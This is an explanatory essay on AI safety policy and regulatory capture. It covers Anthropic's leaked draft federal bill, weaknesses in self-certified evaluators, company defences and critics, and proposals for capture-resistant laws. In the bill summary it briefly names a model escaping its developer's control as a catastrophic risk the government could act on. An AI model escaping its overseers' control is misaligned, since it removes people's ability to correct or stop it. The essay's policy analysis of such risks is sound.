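On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is among the most useful evidence about Anthropic's motives because it shows what the company would accept as law, not just what an executive is willing to say in a public essay.

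*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaked bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act.

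Hashim points out that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

Independent evaluators would examine the models, but these evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the payment could not depend on the result. This protection is weak, because an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Credit-rating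 agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued securities paid for their ratings.

The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, though not laws on child safety or civil rights. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have overridden mostly the same laws, but it set standards for evaluators and made it easier to block a model. Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department no power to set such standards later. The omission is strange for a company whose chief executive argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. But Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on automated AI research.

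#### Anthropic's defence

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been making since June. The bill was weaker in one important respect, since Amodei had called in his June essay for the government to authorize and inspect private testers.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a fuller defence. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and answers it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. He said the thresholds came from California law. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse, and pointed out that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere.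 He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

The worry about abuse has some basis, because export controls had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. Mowshowitz accepts that officials might misuse the power, but thinks they should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Anthropic chose the opposite order, which is safer for the company. A quick hearing after the model is stopped would still protect a company from arbitrary treatment, without leaving a dangerous model in use during the court case.

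In early December Amodei responded to the criticism himself. According to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report with a translation of his post, he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as something like a finished bill and that the provision on state laws was too broad. He said the company would support all five elements of his November essay, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states could exceed. He also defended Anthropic's earlier compromises as attempts to get the strictest rules that could pass.

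The leaked draft is poor evidence for Sacks's kind of capture, because small rivals could easily afford cheap, self-certified audits. It fits much better with the kind most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared, in which a company supports weak rules that also prevent stronger ones. Political compromise may explain part of the draft's weakness, but compromise usually comes after an opening offer, and Anthropic's offer was already weaker than a bill with sponsors from both parties.

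### Delays, warnings and share prices

Companies have also done things that cost them money. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and later delayed its next training run, and OpenAI paused some of its own training.

Such acts are evidence of sincere fear only if a company looking for publicity would not have done the same. The decision on Mythos is ambiguous as evidence, because Anthropic lost sales but also showed potential customers that it had built something extraordinarily powerful. The training delay is better evidence, since postponing a model does not impress customers and gives rivals time to catch up. But outsiders cannot know how much the delay set Anthropic back, and the company may have needed some of the time anyway.

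The companies also have to keep their staff. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of the two companies now consider the strongest unreleased models too dangerous to release, and that some would rather not train any more models. A delay that keeps these employees from resigning serves the company's interests, but it does so because the people who know the models best are worried about them.

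The stock market gives some support to the publicity explanation. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares soared on 30 November, the day Amodei published his proposals for federal regulation. On the same day the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack modern encryption standards, so investors had at least two reasons to think its technology was powerful, and one day's trading can't show how much each contributed to the rise. The rise does suggest that shareholders did not expect an imminent law that would badly damage Anthropic's profits.

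Publicity alone doesn't explain why Amodei asked for something as specific as a government power to stop training. But asking for a law carries little risk for him when the president opposes it and Congress seems unlikely to pass it. His support will mean more once a strict bill has a real chance of passing.

### Whether sincerity answers the charge

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) calls the theories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders had the same fears before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

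Alexander's evidence for the first includes surveys of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the views of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, turned to activism that year. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company.

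This is strong evidence that company publicists did not invent the fear. It is much weaker support for the companies' proposals, because Bengio or Kokotajlo could think a model might kill everyone and still think Anthropic's bill was terrible. Many of the draft's angriest critics were safety advocates who share the company's stated fears.

On the second point, Alexander cites a 62-page discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he hoped competing AI developers could be made to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei therefore supported coordination long before he had a financial interest in Anthropic.

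The same history is less favorable to OpenAI, so one leader's early sincerity shouldn't be taken as evidence of another's. Hedley recalls, in a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Sincerity also does not show that a particular bill is sound. Interests probably affect the details of a law more than anyone's basic beliefs. Amodei's fear of superintelligence does not determine whether the threshold for blocking a model should be 50 casualties or 10, or whether a laboratory may choose its own auditor. Those decisions determine how much the law costs Anthropic, and an honest person can easily come to think that the cheaper option is also wiser.

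Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is strongest against the idea that companies want heavy regulation to eliminate competitors, because a government that can block a rival's model can also block the company's own, as Anthropic has discovered. But supporting a weak federal law to prevent stronger state laws would make sense for a company.

#### What a suspect motive shows

A danger can be real even if someone profits from warning about it. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from people's fear of fire, but fires do destroy houses. The motive affects only how much weight the warning deserves as evidence.

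Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose also that the developer would issue a warning in 90% of cases where the model was dangerous, but also in 80% of cases where it was harmless, because warnings attract investors. A warning should then raise the legislator's estimate only to 53%. If an outside tester also detected 90% of dangerous models but raised a false alarm about only 20% of harmless ones, an alarm from that tester should raise the estimate from 50% to 82%. These figures are invented, but they show why a legislator should want independent tests more if they distrust the companies.

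### Laws that are harder to capture

Regulatory capture is a particular risk in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. Legislators can't remove these conditions, but they can write laws that are less vulnerable to capture.

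Exempting small developers takes away most of the profit large companies could make from raising their rivals' costs. The exemption should cover paperwork and annual audits, but a small firm should still have to test its model if there is good evidence that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The government could pay for that test so that it doesn't bankrupt the firm. A gradual increase in duties would also be better than a sudden jump at $500 million, which gives a growing company a reason to stay just below that threshold.

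If AI companies can choose and pay their own evaluators, lenient evaluators will tend to win the contracts. A regulator could instead license evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute. Rotating the assignments every few years would also help, although a new team needs time to learn how a company works. Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding, so that policymakers don't have to rely on companies to explain the technology.

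Regulators and companies recruit from the same small pool. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees predicted that industry would eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. A law could make senior officials wait a year or two before working for a company they had regulated, and keep new officials away from decisions about their former employers. Very strict limits would make it harder to hire people who understand frontier models, who are already scarce, because few would join an agency if it ended their careers in the field. Paying officials during the waiting period would make recruitment easier.

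Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that AI companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare or the environmental effects of data centres. A law that also covered harms from products already on sale would prevent companies from limiting the discussion to unproven threats. An agency that deals only with catastrophic risks at a few laboratories will hear mostly from those laboratories. The broader law would also give patients' groups, trade unions and civil rights organizations reasons to follow the regulator's work and to complain if it became too friendly with the companies.

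Giving a regulator wider duties could also let groups outside the AI industry capture it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. These groups could use a regulator to keep out a cheaper competitor, just as a large AI laboratory could. For example, a medical association might ask for a rule against AI diagnosis in the name of patient safety. The regulator would be better protected if the law required it, before restricting a product, to show evidence that the product leaves patients worse off than the care they would otherwise receive.
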